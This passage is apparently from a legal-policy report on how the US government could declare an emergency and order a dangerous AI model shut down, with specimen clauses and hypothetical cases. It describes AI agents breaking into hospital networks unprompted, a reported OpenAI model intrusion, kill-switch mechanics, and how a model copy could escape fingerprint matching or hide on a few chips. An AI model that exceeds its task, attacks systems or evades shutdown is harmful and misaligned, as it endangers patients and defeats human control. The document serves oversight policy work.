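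The Harvard Law Review essay considers an American developer with foreign users, as in Case B. Its ranking probably reverses in Case A. The foreign operator already has the weights at home, so little is left to withhold from it. It needs computing power from Americans, and the essay notes that BIS has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the export regulations. Under IEEPA, the president could forbid the cloud company in Virginia to serve that customer.

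IEEPA also has an advantage in enforcement. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that export controls work only where there is something physical to inspect. Officials can check a shipment's serial numbers or visit the warehouse. But a user of a cloud model can hide their location with commercial software, and an American can pass the model's answers on to anyone. These are good objections to a rule that sorts users by nationality, but they are much weaker against an order to stop 20,000 chips in a known building, because an inspector can visit the building and check.

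### Asking Congress for a power to stop models

Rozenshtein thought the June letter had a plausible legal basis but objected to how the government had used it. The letter set no standards, the two sides disagreed about the facts, and the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court. He argued that if the government means to switch advanced models on and off, Congress has to provide "meaningful standards and a defined process".

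Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for such a power two days before the letter arrived. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares advanced models to aircraft, which must pass safety tests before they fly. Under his proposal, a qualified outside body would have to test any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. The government could block or reverse a release if the tests showed unacceptable danger from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, or automated research that speeds up the other three. Amodei would limit the power to those four risks and wants protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

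Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. A large company can afford testing more easily than a small one. But Anthropic was also the first company whose models the government shut down, so it has good reason to want rules that bind officials. Amodei's proposal depends on outside testing, but officials in the imagined crisis have only one night, so they would need some way to act first and test afterwards.

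*Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (Maldonado, 2026) calls for written notice, a chance to respond and repair, fixed timelines and an appeal. The government would give the company a set period to fix a jailbreak and would escalate only if the repair failed. Officials would also have to show that the dangerous capability isn't already available in open or foreign models. These rules seem sensible for a flaw that nobody has exploited yet, but they fit an attack in progress less well. Maldonado makes an exception for a "credible risk of catastrophic harm".

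The Center for American Progress has shifted its emphasis from existing powers to a new law. Its *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) says Congress may need to give presidents a clear, temporary power to restrict a model. Companies could go to court, the government would have to disclose what it did, and Congress might be able to override the restriction. The group wants these safeguards whatever law a president uses, so they would apply to an IEEPA order too.

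The most concrete proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that Representatives Lieu and Moran introduced on July 23. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to stop a model after a "covered incident", with no foreign link required. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Disobeying could cost up to $20 million a day.

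Under the bill, a covered incident includes a model pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example where critical infrastructure is involved. The break-ins that the imagined model commits during unrelated work would probably qualify. The bill would probably not have authorized the June shutdown, because a jailbreak that researchers had demonstrated only in structured testing would not be a covered incident. The bill also covers only companies that, with their affiliates, earn at least $500 million a year from the technology, unless the department changes the definition. The Ohio company in Case C has 90 customers and could easily earn less than that.

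The bill would also require companies to maintain the technical means to stop their models. A supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Lieu said that no law now guarantees they can. This is an advantage over an emergency order, which is of little use if nobody at the company knows how to carry it out. Pressure for legislation grew in July after an OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) reported that Representative Trahan, a sponsor of a separate bill on advanced AI, thought the break-in could be the first of a series of escalating accidents. Any bill this Congress does not pass will lapse in early January 2027.

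### Distrust of the power itself

Other writers see the favoritism that worries Amodei as a reason to be wary of the whole idea. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to loosen contract terms that barred the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon labeled it a supply chain risk, which it had never done to an American company. The R Street Institute argues that the June letter used export controls selectively against a "disfavored firm". The same jailbreak worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but Commerce took no action against that model. The institute worries more that any later administration can now do the same to a company it finds inconvenient, without having to show actual harm.

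Other critics had similar suspicions. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, who called the move "baffling". The administration had been willing to loosen controls on selling advanced chips to China, yet it cut off close allies from Anthropic's models. The Center for American Progress worries that a president could secretly give the Republican Party early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the Democrats, or hold back one company's model while approving a rival's in which the president's family had invested. These abuses are hypothetical, but secrecy would make them hard to detect. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that the administration still hadn't published its framework for reviewing new models, so outsiders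 could not tell which ones it covered.

A few days before the June letter, the legal scholar Heath made a more general argument in Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026), an essay on Trump's voluntary review order. The essay describes a style of government that works by controlling the points through which goods, money or information must pass. Officials who control such a point can reward allies and punish enemies. The largest companies may not mind, because they have the access to shape officials' decisions and can present themselves as "trusted partners" while smaller rivals are left out. Heath thinks that making the review mandatory would only entrench this. ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* reports a related warning from a scholar named Stout, who points to the 1990s encryption export controls as a security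 measure that ended up protecting established companies.

The argument about entrenchment applies mainly to approval before release, which a small company may lack the money or connections to get. An order to stop a model that is breaking into hospitals doesn't create that kind of barrier. Selective use is the more serious danger, and IEEPA does little to prevent it, since the president decides when there is an emergency and whom to name. *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers* (Somin 2026) urges Congress to start limiting such powers generally. A drafter can reduce the problem somewhat by describing the attacks in the order and applying the same test to any other model doing the same thing. But if the government had no power to intervene, the operator's managers, who have a financial interest in the decision, would decide whether the model stayed online over the weekend.

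### Where the views part

The first disagreement is over whether the threat is foreign, as IEEPA requires. The foreign accounts behind half of the break-ins in Case B are much better evidence of a foreign threat than the origin of the chips. A new statute could drop the requirement.

People also differ over what the government must forbid. Maldonado would try narrower steps before a shutdown, such as blocking one dangerous capability. That works only if someone knows which capability to block. The engineers in the imagined crisis don't yet know which safeguard failed, so a full stop is probably the only safe order for the first night.

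Another dispute is whether model weights are information. LawAI suggested in its discussion of free speech that weights may be easier to restrict than source code, because they tell a computer what to do but people can't read them. But Legion LegalTech argued in its suit against the June letter that Fable 5 was protected informational material.

A cutoff would also affect people who depend on the model. Maldonado expects careful buyers to split their work among several suppliers or to hesitate before using American models for anything critical. The government has the same worry about its own suppliers. In a June 5 national security memorandum, Trump told agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system their personnel rely on without the government's knowledge and approval. A week later, Commerce imposed that kind of cutoff on allied users. The AI Kill Switch Act would have officials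 consider moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version of the model. An IEEPA order could permit something similar through licenses, but this would help only if a backup already existed.

Nobody knows whether courts would uphold an IEEPA order. The word "prohibit" gives it a stronger legal basis than the tariffs had. But *The President Doesn’t Have Unlimited Power to Impose Import Bans* (Somin, 2026) argues that most of the legal limits on tariffs also apply to import bans, which suggests that the word alone would not be enough to uphold an order. Heath predicted that courts would immediately frustrate a mandatory permit system that lacked a plausible basis in statute. Commerce did at least cite statutes in June. Even an order that courts eventually strike down may stay in effect through a model's most dangerous days.

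The remaining question is whether the government could stop a purely domestic company (Case C). The chip theory is these writers' only argument for using IEEPA in that case, and export controls would not help either.

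## Declaring the emergency and naming the model

An order against the hospital-hacking model would first declare an emergency and then define the model it covers. Officials can finish the declaration in an evening because it is mostly procedure. Defining the model is harder because engineers can copy, rename and alter it in minutes.

### The steps and their deadlines

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 governs how an emergency begins and ends, and IEEPA adds duties to consult and report. The steps below for the National Emergencies Act come from OFAC's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, and those for IEEPA come from GovInfo's *Title 50—War and National Defense*.

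| Step | What the law requires | Possible on the first night? |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | The president consults Congress beforehand "in every possible instance" | Yes, by phone |
| Declaration | The president specifically declares a national emergency | Yes |
| Statement of powers | The president names the provisions of law that officials will use | Yes, in the same document |
| Notice | The declaration goes immediately to Congress and into the Federal Register, the government's daily journal | Congress yes; printing takes days |
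| Report | The president immediately sends Congress a report on the use of IEEPA | Yes |
| Follow-up | The president reports on actions taken at least every six months, and separately on spending | Later |
| Renewal | The emergency lapses after a year unless the president publishes a notice and sends it to Congress in the 90 days before | Later |
| Termination | The president issues a proclamation, or Congress passes a joint resolution that becomes law | Later |

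The report has to cover five points: the circumstances, why they amount to an unusual threat from abroad, what the president will do, why that is necessary, and which foreign countries it concerns. It can be short. When President Biden used IEEPA in his 2023 order on AI, he sent the Speaker of the House a four-paragraph letter the same day. The letter opens *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2023).

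An order may not be published until days after it is signed. President Trump signed an order about the power grid on Wednesday, August 26, 2026, and it appeared in the Federal Register the following Monday. An order can take effect on signature, but under the Federal Register Act, until it is filed, it does not bind anyone who has no actual knowledge of it. Officials should therefore deliver the order to the operator and the cloud company the night it is signed, and the order should state the hour it takes effect.

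Congress is unlikely to end the emergency in time to matter. Since 1985 it has needed a joint resolution, which the president can veto. The fast-track timetable gives each house 15 days in committee and three more before a vote, so the process can take 36 days even if the two houses agree. By comparison, the June shutdown of Anthropic's models lasted 18 days. A president who wants to reassure critics can issue a proclamation that sets an end date. Ending the emergency does not cancel penalties for earlier violations, so a cloud company that ignored the order and waited for it to expire could still be penalized.

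### A new emergency or an existing one

Two national emergencies already in force cover related subjects. President Obama declared one of them, over malicious cyber activity, in Executive Order 13694 of April 1, 2015. Federal Register (2015) lists three orders that have amended it and the yearly notice continuing the emergency, dated March 24, 2026. Under this order, the Treasury can freeze the property of people it finds responsible for such activity, without further approval from the president.

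The order's coverage has changed twice since the start of 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Changes to National Cyber Policy in the Trump Administration*, Obama limited sanctions to "significant" events, and Biden's Executive Order 14144 of January 2025 removed that threshold. Trump then narrowed the order in June 2025. *Trump Guts Biden-Era Cyber Order, Ends Sanctions for Domestic Hackers* (Jackson, 2025) reports that it now applies only to "foreign persons". Trump's stated aim was to prevent "misuse against domestic political opponents".

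In Case A, the Treasury could put the foreign operator on its sanctions list that night. It would have to determine that the company was responsible for the break-ins. The company would dispute this, because some of its agents acted without anyone asking them to, but its position would weaken once its managers knew about the attacks and chose to keep the model online. However, the listing would freeze the whole company and include no instruction about the model.

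In Case B, the Treasury could not list the San Francisco developer. It could list the foreigners whose accounts were used in half of the known break-ins, but the model would keep running for everyone else.

A president can also sign a new order under an existing emergency. Trump did this with Executive Order 13984 of January 2021, which extended the cyber emergency to cloud computing and provided for limits on the accounts of foreigners who use American cloud services for attacks. Biden's 2023 order on AI also rested partly on the cyber emergency, and he used it again in Executive Order 14144 (his report on that order is in *House Document 119-13*). So there is precedent for treating AI as part of the cyber threat.

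The text of IEEPA that OFAC publishes requires a new declaration for "any new threat". The 2015 emergency is about malicious activity, but when an agent breaks into a hospital during unrelated work, there may be no malicious person involved. The developer in Case B would have a decent argument that this is a new kind of threat.

Executive Order 13873, the 2019 order on foreign technology in American networks, fits worse. PRIA's *National Emergency on Shady Tech Supply Chains Extended One Year* (2026) reports that Trump has continued the order's emergency through May 15, 2027. But the operator in Case A comes from a country under no US sanctions, so Commerce would first have to find that the company or its government is a foreign adversary. The order also fits Case B poorly because the technology there is American.

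Declaring a new emergency is the better choice. Any route that stops the model in Case B needs the president's signature anyway, so the declaration adds only a paragraph to the order. The order can also cite the 2015 emergency in case a court rejects the new one.

The drafter still has to decide how broadly to describe the threat. If the declaration mentions only one model, officials will need a new declaration when a second model starts doing the same thing. A declaration about the dangers of AI in general would look like an attempt to regulate an industry by decree. A sensible compromise is to declare an emergency over AI systems that break into critical infrastructure and apply the prohibitions only to the designated model.

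### The power grid order as a template

The grid order, Executive Order 14421, is the newest model for a declaration about technology. The White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* and several early law firm alerts number it 14420, but the official copy, the Federal Register's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026), uses 14421. McGuireWoods' *DOE Issues Request for Information on Securing U.S. Bulk-Power System* (2026) describes the order as "previously numbered EO 14420".

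Trump's findings are general. They refer to "certain foreign actors" who exploit weaknesses in the grid, to equipment that "might have digital backdoors", and to the danger of relying on imports, but they mention no particular attack or company. That may be enough for a program covering a whole class of equipment, but an order that shuts down one company's product needs specifics. One sentence worth borrowing states that the threat exists both in individual transactions and in transactions as a class, which makes it harder for a cloud company to argue that its own contract is harmless.

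The order targets equipment from a "Covered Foreign Entity". This means a country under a US arms embargo, anyone its government owns, controls or directs, anyone under its jurisdiction, and others whose conduct the Secretary of Energy finds harmful to the United States. Stoel Rives' *New National Emergency Reaches Grid Equipment You Are Buying* counts roughly two dozen governments on the embargo list. The operator in Case A would fall outside that list, and the developer in Case B is American, with a foreign state fund holding only 12 percent. IEEPA requires only that some foreigner have an interest in the property, so an AI order can name its target and omit the "Covered Foreign Entity" category.

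Trabish (2026), in *Trump ban on foreign grid components sparks industry concern over cost, practicality*, reported that industry has also objected to the category, complaining that the order restricts equipment by geography rather than by function and capability. The complaint would be stronger against an AI order, since the hospitals face the same danger in all three cases.

The order would also be too slow for a crisis, because it prohibits a transaction only after the Secretary has determined that it involves a covered entity and poses an undue or unacceptable risk. Before making that determination, the Secretary must coordinate with the White House budget office and consult four other senior officials. Baker McKenzie and Stoel Rives both point out that the core ban is therefore not self-executing. Trump's similar grid order of May 2020 produced only one prohibition, which came more than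 seven months later and covered a narrow class of utilities. In an AI order, the president should make the determination in the text, so that the ban takes effect at the stated hour, and leave the Secretary to decide about models that turn up later.

The part to copy most closely deals with equipment already installed. The main ban covers only transactions initiated after the date of the order, but the Secretary may set conditions on the "continued use, operation, maintenance, servicing, or updating" of older equipment, and may require owners to isolate, disconnect or remove it. A model already running on rented servers is in much the same position as a transformer already in a substation, so an order that covered only new contracts would leave the model running.

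Before ordering a disconnection, the Secretary must consider safety, the availability of secure replacements and the continuity of essential services, and may phase the disconnection in. These considerations also matter for an AI order, because some hospitals may depend on the model, but officials should address them through licenses after the shutdown begins.

The grid order also contains a cross-reference error. It directs the Secretary to manage transactions prohibited under section 1, but section 1 contains only the findings, and the prohibitions are in section 2. The 2020 order had the prohibitions in section 1, so someone probably reused its text without correcting the reference. A similar error in an AI order would give the operator's lawyers something to argue about right away.

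### Writing the findings

A specimen declaration could read:

> I find that [model], which [operator] runs on servers in [place], has broken into the networks of at least [number] hospitals since [date]. Investigators have so far traced [number] of these intrusions to accounts in [countries]. On [date and hour], federal officials told [operator] of the attacks, and it declined to take the model offline. [Foreign persons] have an interest in [the weights, the servers or contracts for access]. AI systems that break into critical infrastructure are an unusual and extraordinary threat to the national security and economy of the United States. The threat has its source in substantial part abroad. I declare a national emergency with respect to this threat, and will use the powers in 50 U.S.C. 1702.

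The facts come before the statutory formula so that a reader can check the formula against them. The last sentence satisfies the duty to name the powers used. The draft uses "at least" and "so far" because investigators will still be counting, and an overestimate would do more harm than a cautious number. The June letter to Anthropic lacked such details.

Each bracket needs a supporting document. The government can show the break-ins with hospital incident reports and server logs, and the refusal with a note of the call to the operator. The foreign property interest is usually easy to prove from a lease, a share register or a customer contract. The grid order expressly counts an interest in a contract for the equipment, and a similar phrase would help the government rely on foreign customers' contracts in Case B.

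The hard part is proving that the threat has a foreign source. Payment records and identity checks are better evidence of a user's location than an internet address, which is easy to disguise. In Case A the government can add that people abroad control the model and have refused to stop it. In Case B it can cite the foreign accounts behind half of the break-ins, but the developer would reply that the unprompted break-ins began in Texas. Describing the threat broadly helps a little, since foreigners also run AI systems that attack American networks, but a judge may ask what those systems have to do with this company. In Case C investigators have no evidence of a foreign source.

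Some of the evidence may come from intelligence agencies. The National Emergencies Act lets the president send significant orders to Congress confidentially where appropriate, so sensitive details could go in a classified annex. The public text should still contain enough for the cloud company's lawyers to understand why the company is cutting off a customer.

### Defining the designated model

A product name is an unreliable way to identify a model, because names are easy to change and one model can have two. An order that mentioned only Claude Fable 5 would have left Mythos 5, the same underlying model, online.

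A file fingerprint looks more precise, but it identifies only exact copies of a file. SHA-256, a standard method, turns a file of any size into a string of 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Identical files always give the same string, and nobody knows how to make two different files match. The smallest change to a file changes about half of the bits. For the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", the fingerprint begins d7a8fbb3. With a full stop at the end, it begins ef537f25.

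A fingerprint can therefore prove that a file is an exact copy, but it is useless against anyone who wants to avoid a match. In a model with a trillion weights, changing the last digit of one weight would not noticeably change the model's answers, but the fingerprint would no longer match. Engineers can also break the match without meaning to, for example by storing the weights at lower precision to save memory or by splitting them into smaller files.

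A definition by capability has the opposite fault of covering too much. Biden's revoked 2023 order defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one with at least tens of billions of parameters (weights) that performs at a high level on tasks posing a serious risk to security, or that someone could easily modify to do so. One example was automatically finding and exploiting software flaws. The definition was workable for a reporting program, where officials could settle doubtful cases by letter. By late 2026 it would cover most of the leading models. In an emergency, a cloud company would have to decide quickly what counts as a high level and as an easy modification, and it would be strictly liable if it guessed wrong.

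The best basis is descent from the original weights:

> "Designated model" means the AI model that [operator] offers as [product], under any name; any copy of all or a substantial part of its weights, in any format or precision; and any model that anyone makes by altering, merging or further training those weights. A file that matches a fingerprint in the annex is a copy. If the Secretary finds that a model trained on the designated model's outputs can carry out the intrusions described in section 1, the Secretary may add that model to this definition by notice to whoever runs it.

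The four approaches give different results:

| What someone runs | Product name | Fingerprint | Capability | Descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same weights, new name | Not covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| One weight changed, new name | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Fine-tuned copy, new name | Not covered | Not covered | Unclear until tested | Covered |
| Distilled model | Not covered | Not covered | Covered if it has the skill | Only if the Secretary adds it |
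| Exact copy that a customer downloaded earlier | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| A rival's unrelated model with similar skills | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further for a particular job. The new weights usually stay close to the originals, so an expert with both sets can normally tell that one came from the other, though this may take longer than the first night. The definition also deliberately covers any version that the operator repairs by further training. The operator would then need a license to put the repaired model back online, so somebody outside the company would have to look at the repair first.

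Distilled models are harder to cover because their makers use only the original model's answers, not its weights. A rule covering every model trained on any of those answers would be far too broad, since people post AI-written text online and other developers train on it. A distilled model may also lack the dangerous behavior. It makes more sense for the Secretary to add such models individually, even though some will run for days before anyone notices them.

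Copies that people have already downloaded easily fit the definition, but the president's power may not extend to them. If the foreign operator in Case A had licensed its weights to an American firm, the license might preserve a foreign interest in that firm's copy. A copy that the developer in Case B gave outright to an American might involve no foreign interest, and the definition cannot create one. IEEPA lets the president define terms as necessary to use the act's powers, and the developer could easily challenge a definition that went beyond those powers.

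### Defining the operator

> "Operator" means [company], any entity it controls, and anyone who takes over from them in running the designated model or controlling access to it. Supplying computing power or reselling access does not by itself make a person an operator.

The words about taking over are meant to stop the company from moving the model to a new shell company at midnight. The clause on control includes the Irish subsidiary in Case B, but a separate clause must still bind it.

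The exception for suppliers and resellers is important because a definition covering everyone who controls access to the model could have made Amazon, Google and Microsoft operators of Fable 5. A later clause forbidding Americans to deal with the operator would then forbid them to deal with those companies. Cloud companies should have their own duties to stop the model, under a separate term such as "host".

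## Banning compute and dealings with the operator

Once the order has defined the designated model, it has to make running that model unlawful, mainly through two clauses. One bars hosts and other suppliers from providing the computing power, and the other restricts dealings with the operator. Officials have used IEEPA for similar bans against two phone apps and business software in Russia.

### The 2020 lists for TikTok and WeChat

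On August 6, 2020, President Trump signed orders against TikTok and WeChat, two Chinese-owned apps. A law firm alert, *Commerce Department Identifies Prohibited WeChat TikTok Transactions* (2020), explains that the orders broadly forbade dealings with the apps' parent companies but gave the Commerce Department 45 days to identify which dealings. The department listed the prohibited TikTok dealings in *Identification of Prohibited Transactions To Implement Executive Order 13942* (2020). Its WeChat list, in *Identification of Prohibited Transactions to Implement Executive Order 13943* (2020), is nearly the same but adds payments.

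| What Commerce forbade | Start for TikTok | Start for WeChat | Counterpart for an AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributing or updating the app through an app store | September 27 | September 20 | Offering the model's app, or listing the model in a cloud marketplace |
| Internet hosting | November 12 | September 20 | Renting out the servers that run the model |
| Content delivery (keeping copies of material close to users) | November 12 | September 20 | Relaying prompts and answers between users and servers |
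| Internet transit or peering that the company arranged directly | November 12 | September 20 | Dedicated network links to the data center |
| Moving money through the app | Not listed | September 20 | Processing payments for access |
| Using the app's code or functions in other software | November 12 | September 20 | Building the model into another product |

Courts blocked both lists before they took effect, and the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Rescission of Identification of Prohibited Transactions With Respect to TikTok and WeChat* (2021) withdrew them after President Biden revoked the underlying orders. They are still the best drafting model because each item corresponds to a recognizable kind of company, and in a crisis a lawyer needs to find the right item quickly. Goodwin's *The U.S. Department Of Commerce Restricts Certain Activities* (2020) set them out for clients in a two-column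 table, with "app store providers such as Apple and Google" beside the first item.

Several other features of the lists are worth copying. They applied despite any existing contract. They banned only the dealings they named, and they expressly protected wages and the storage of user data. They also let Commerce add items later, which would help if the drafter had forgotten something. They covered only dealings between companies, so users could go on exchanging messages without breaking the law, although, as Willkie (2020) pointed out, users would have had no working app once the hosting ban began.

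The dates of the TikTok bans are a poor model for a crisis. Commerce delayed most of the bans because the president had allowed until November 12 to resolve the security concerns, and it said it might lift them if that happened (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2020). The delay left time to negotiate a sale, but for 46 days Americans would have been able to use TikTok without getting updates from an app store, including security fixes. An AI order should reverse the sequence by stopping the servers first and dealing with app stores and payments the next day.

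Copying the geographic limits would weaken the order even more. Commerce forbade hosting that kept the apps working "within the land and maritime borders" of the United States, and it exempted activities connected with using the apps abroad. With the same wording in Case A, the cloud company in Virginia could keep running the model for the three-quarters of users who live abroad, and their agents could still break into American hospitals.

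### The ban on cloud services to Russia

The Treasury's 2024 ban on services to Russia depends instead on where the recipient is. OFAC's *Prohibition on Certain Information Technology and Software Services* forbids US persons anywhere, and anyone operating from the United States, from supplying certain services "directly or indirectly" to anyone located in Russia. It covers advice on information technology and the design of computer systems, as well as technical support and cloud-based services for software that companies use to manage their business or to design and manufacture products.

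OFAC said the ban aimed to disrupt the Russian defense industry's reliance on Western computer systems. This makes it useful precedent for using an IEEPA order to cut off a cloud service, even when nobody ships any goods. But the ban applies according to where the customer is. An order aimed at one AI model should forbid the service wherever the customer, the operator or the server is, as long as the supplier is under US jurisdiction.

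OFAC signed the ban on June 12, 2024, and it took effect three months later. OFAC announced it together with general licenses, including ones for energy, telecommunications and software updates for medical devices. Officials stopping a model overnight would have to write the most important exceptions before the order is signed, because companies would not have three months to ask about them.

A drafter who copies the category of advice would ban outside security firms from helping to find the failed safeguard. Orrick's *Sweeping New US Sanctions and Export Controls Intensify Pressure on Russia* describes the category as expertise that solves a client's problems with software, hardware or a whole computer system, which would include that help. The compute clause should therefore cover maintenance that keeps the machines running the model and leave out advice.

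### The compute clause

A specimen could read:

> (a) No person in the United States, and no US person anywhere, may supply computing services for running the designated model, either directly or through a company it controls. This ban applies if a foreign country or national has, or had when the president signed this order, any interest in the designated model, in the machines that run it or in a contract for access to it.
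>
> (b) "Computing services" means renting out or hosting chips or servers; selling, leasing or delivering them; maintaining or updating them; and carrying data between the designated model and its users under a contract with the operator or a host. It does not include electricity, water, fire protection or ordinary internet access.
>
> (c) A host that receives this order from the Secretary must stop the designated model within one hour. Anyone else must stop supplying computing services within one hour of learning, or having reason to know, that the services are for running the designated model.
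>
> (d) A host must keep the stored weights and activity logs unaltered.
>
> (e) This section applies despite any earlier contract, license or permit.

Paragraph (a) also covers American cloud companies' foreign data centers. A US company often runs these through a local subsidiary. The usual definition of a US person would exclude that subsidiary, so the specimen also mentions companies that a US person controls. Without those words, the operator in Case A could ask its American host to move the job from Virginia to Frankfurt.

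The reference to the time of signing is meant to keep the developer in Case B from escaping the order by canceling its contracts with foreign customers. Those customers are probably the government's best evidence of a foreign interest, and once the contracts were canceled, the developer could argue that only some of its shareholders were foreign. A court might agree, since IEEPA covers property in which a foreigner "has" an interest, in the present tense. But the government could fairly reply that a party should not be able to avoid an order it has already received by canceling contracts.

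Whether to require knowledge is the most contestable part. The 2020 lists included no knowledge test, and civil liability under IEEPA can be strict. That is tolerable for a company hosting TikTok, which knows it is doing so. But a cloud company may not know what a customer is running, because anyone with a credit card can rent a few chips and load an encrypted file onto them. If the company were liable anyway, its safest course would be to suspend every customer it could not vouch for.

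The specimen avoids this by making knowledge part of the prohibition, so a host that neither knows nor has reason to know doesn't violate the order. LawAI describes similar export rules on missiles and on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. They apply when an exporter "knows or has reason to suspect" a forbidden use, and officials can remove doubt about whether they apply by sending a letter. Under the specimen, the Secretary could likewise start the hour by sending a host the number of a suspicious account.

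Officials might object that a knowledge test rewards a host for not looking. Covering hosts that had "reason to know" partly addresses this, because a host would struggle to plead ignorance if it ignored a file matching a fingerprint in the order's annex, or an unfamiliar account that rented thousands of chips an hour after the shutdown. Cloud companies will object that the phrase pressures them to inspect customers' files. The order could reduce that worry by stating that nobody has to break a customer's encryption.

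### What happens in the first hour

Most of the work to be done within the hour is simple. The government should serve the order on the operator and the host at the same time. Business customers will usually learn of the order when their requests start to fail, or from a public notice.

| Minutes | Host | Business customer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | Call the Secretary's office on a published number to check that the order is genuine | Stop sending work to the model |
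| 10 to 20 | Find the operator's accounts and machines, including any rented through resellers | Cancel passwords and access keys that the model's agents hold |
| 20 to 40 | Turn off automatic restarts, refuse new requests and stop the running jobs | Move urgent work to staff or to another model |
| 40 to 60 | Cut the machines' network links, lock the stored weights and report to the Secretary | Save the record of what the agents did |

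The host has to turn off automatic restarts because cloud software commonly restarts a crashed job on another machine. For customers, the most important step is canceling the model's access keys. An agent that manages a company's email or billing has keys to those systems, and unless the company cancels them, they will still work if somebody restarts the model abroad.

A developer that has prepared can stop its own model much faster than this. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the jobs in which the company's research models produce output, and halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. OpenAI's broader November 2026 account of its safeguards, *Managing frontier AI risk*, also covers the system, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* repeats the 35-second figure from that account.

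凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how this works. A monitoring system sends Control Room the identification number of the job to be stopped. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission, and rejects the request if it doesn't. The delay can be up to 35 seconds because the software briefly stores recent permissions instead of checking them for every request. If Control Room fails or somebody tampers with it, the software rejects all the requests it governs.

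The figure applies to research jobs. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI says its public services run on a more centralized system with its own procedures for taking models down, but its report doesn't include how long those procedures take. The technical work probably takes less than an hour at a company with such controls. Anthropic took about four hours and 40 minutes to cut off users after the June letter arrived, and it first had to work out what the letter required, so a clear order would save more time than a faster shutdown system.

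A host usually has less precise control over what it shuts down. It can see which machines a customer rents and how hard they are working, but it may not be able to tell which of the customer's models each machine is running. In Case B, the Texas cloud company might know only that the developer is using 60,000 chips. The developer could spend the first half hour stopping the designated model and identifying the machines that run something else. If the developer refuses to help, the host should disconnect all 60,000 chips. That would take harmless models offline too, but the developer could have prevented it by helping.

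### How many chips a hidden copy needs

The compute clause can shut down a service used by millions of people, but it can do very little to stop one person with a copy of the weights and a few chips from running the model.

To run at a useful speed, a model normally has to fit in the memory of the chips that run it. The memory its weights need is the number of weights multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. A model with one trillion weights at one byte each needs

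1,000,000,000,000 × 1 byte = 1,000 gigabytes (GB).

Nvidia's GB300 generation has 288 GB of memory per chip, up from 192 GB in the previous generation, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's next-gen Vera Rubin NVL576 AI server* (2025). Its newer Rubin chips have roughly 300 GB each, based on Nvidia's specification of 12 million GB for a data center with 40,000 of them. Engineers can also store each model weight in half a byte, usually with some loss of quality.

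| Chip | Memory per chip | Chips needed at one byte per weight | Chips needed at half a byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 (an older Nvidia chip) | 141 GB | 8 | 4 |
| GB200 generation | 192 GB | 6 | 3 |
| GB300 generation | 288 GB | 4 | 2 |

Eight H200 chips fit in one ordinary server. Four GB300 chips hold 1,152 GB in total, which leaves 152 GB for the text the model is working on. The memory each conversation or agent needs varies a lot with the length of the text and the design of the model, but at 5 GB each, one copy on four chips could handle 30 at a time.

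The operator in Case A rents 20,000 chips in Virginia. If they are of this kind, they can run 5,000 copies of the model and 150,000 conversations or agents at once, enough for 3 percent of the operator's 5 million users to be active at the same time. If the host disconnects the chips and somebody starts a single copy elsewhere, capacity falls to 30 conversations or agents. That is too few for a mass-market product, but 30 agents working day and night could still do serious harm to hospitals.

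A hidden copy would also be hard to find because it would use little power. Nvidia's data center of 40,000 chips uses 100 megawatts, or 2.5 kilowatts per chip including supporting equipment. At that rate, the Virginia site draws 50 megawatts, about as much as a small city, which an inspector would easily notice. A copy running on four chips would draw 10 kilowatts, about as much as a home charger for an electric car.

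The clause is still useful. In the imagined crisis, much of the danger comes from scale, because many customers are running agents and some of those agents break into networks without being asked. Ending the mass service stops nearly all of these break-ins. The remaining risk is that someone deliberately keeps a forbidden copy running, and investigators can look for that person as they would for any other criminal.

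### The operator clause

The second clause forbids running the model as well as supplying the means to run it. As a list of prohibited transactions, it could read:

> (a) If a foreign interest described in section 2(a) exists, no person in the United States, and no US person anywhere, may:
>
> 1. run the designated model, or let a company that person controls run it;
> 2. help the operator move the designated model to other machines or another company;
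> 3. buy, sell or resell access to the designated model, or distribute software made for reaching it;
> 4. build the designated model into another product, or connect its agents to a computer system;
> 5. process payments for access to the designated model.
>
> (b) Items 1 and 2 bind a person one hour after that person receives this order or has reason to know of it. From noon on the following day, items 3 to 5 bind anyone who knows or has reason to know of this order.
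>
> (c) An individual who only asks the designated model for answers does not violate this section.
>
> (d) All other dealings with the operator remain lawful, including paying wages and rent. The Secretary may add an item by notice to those it binds.

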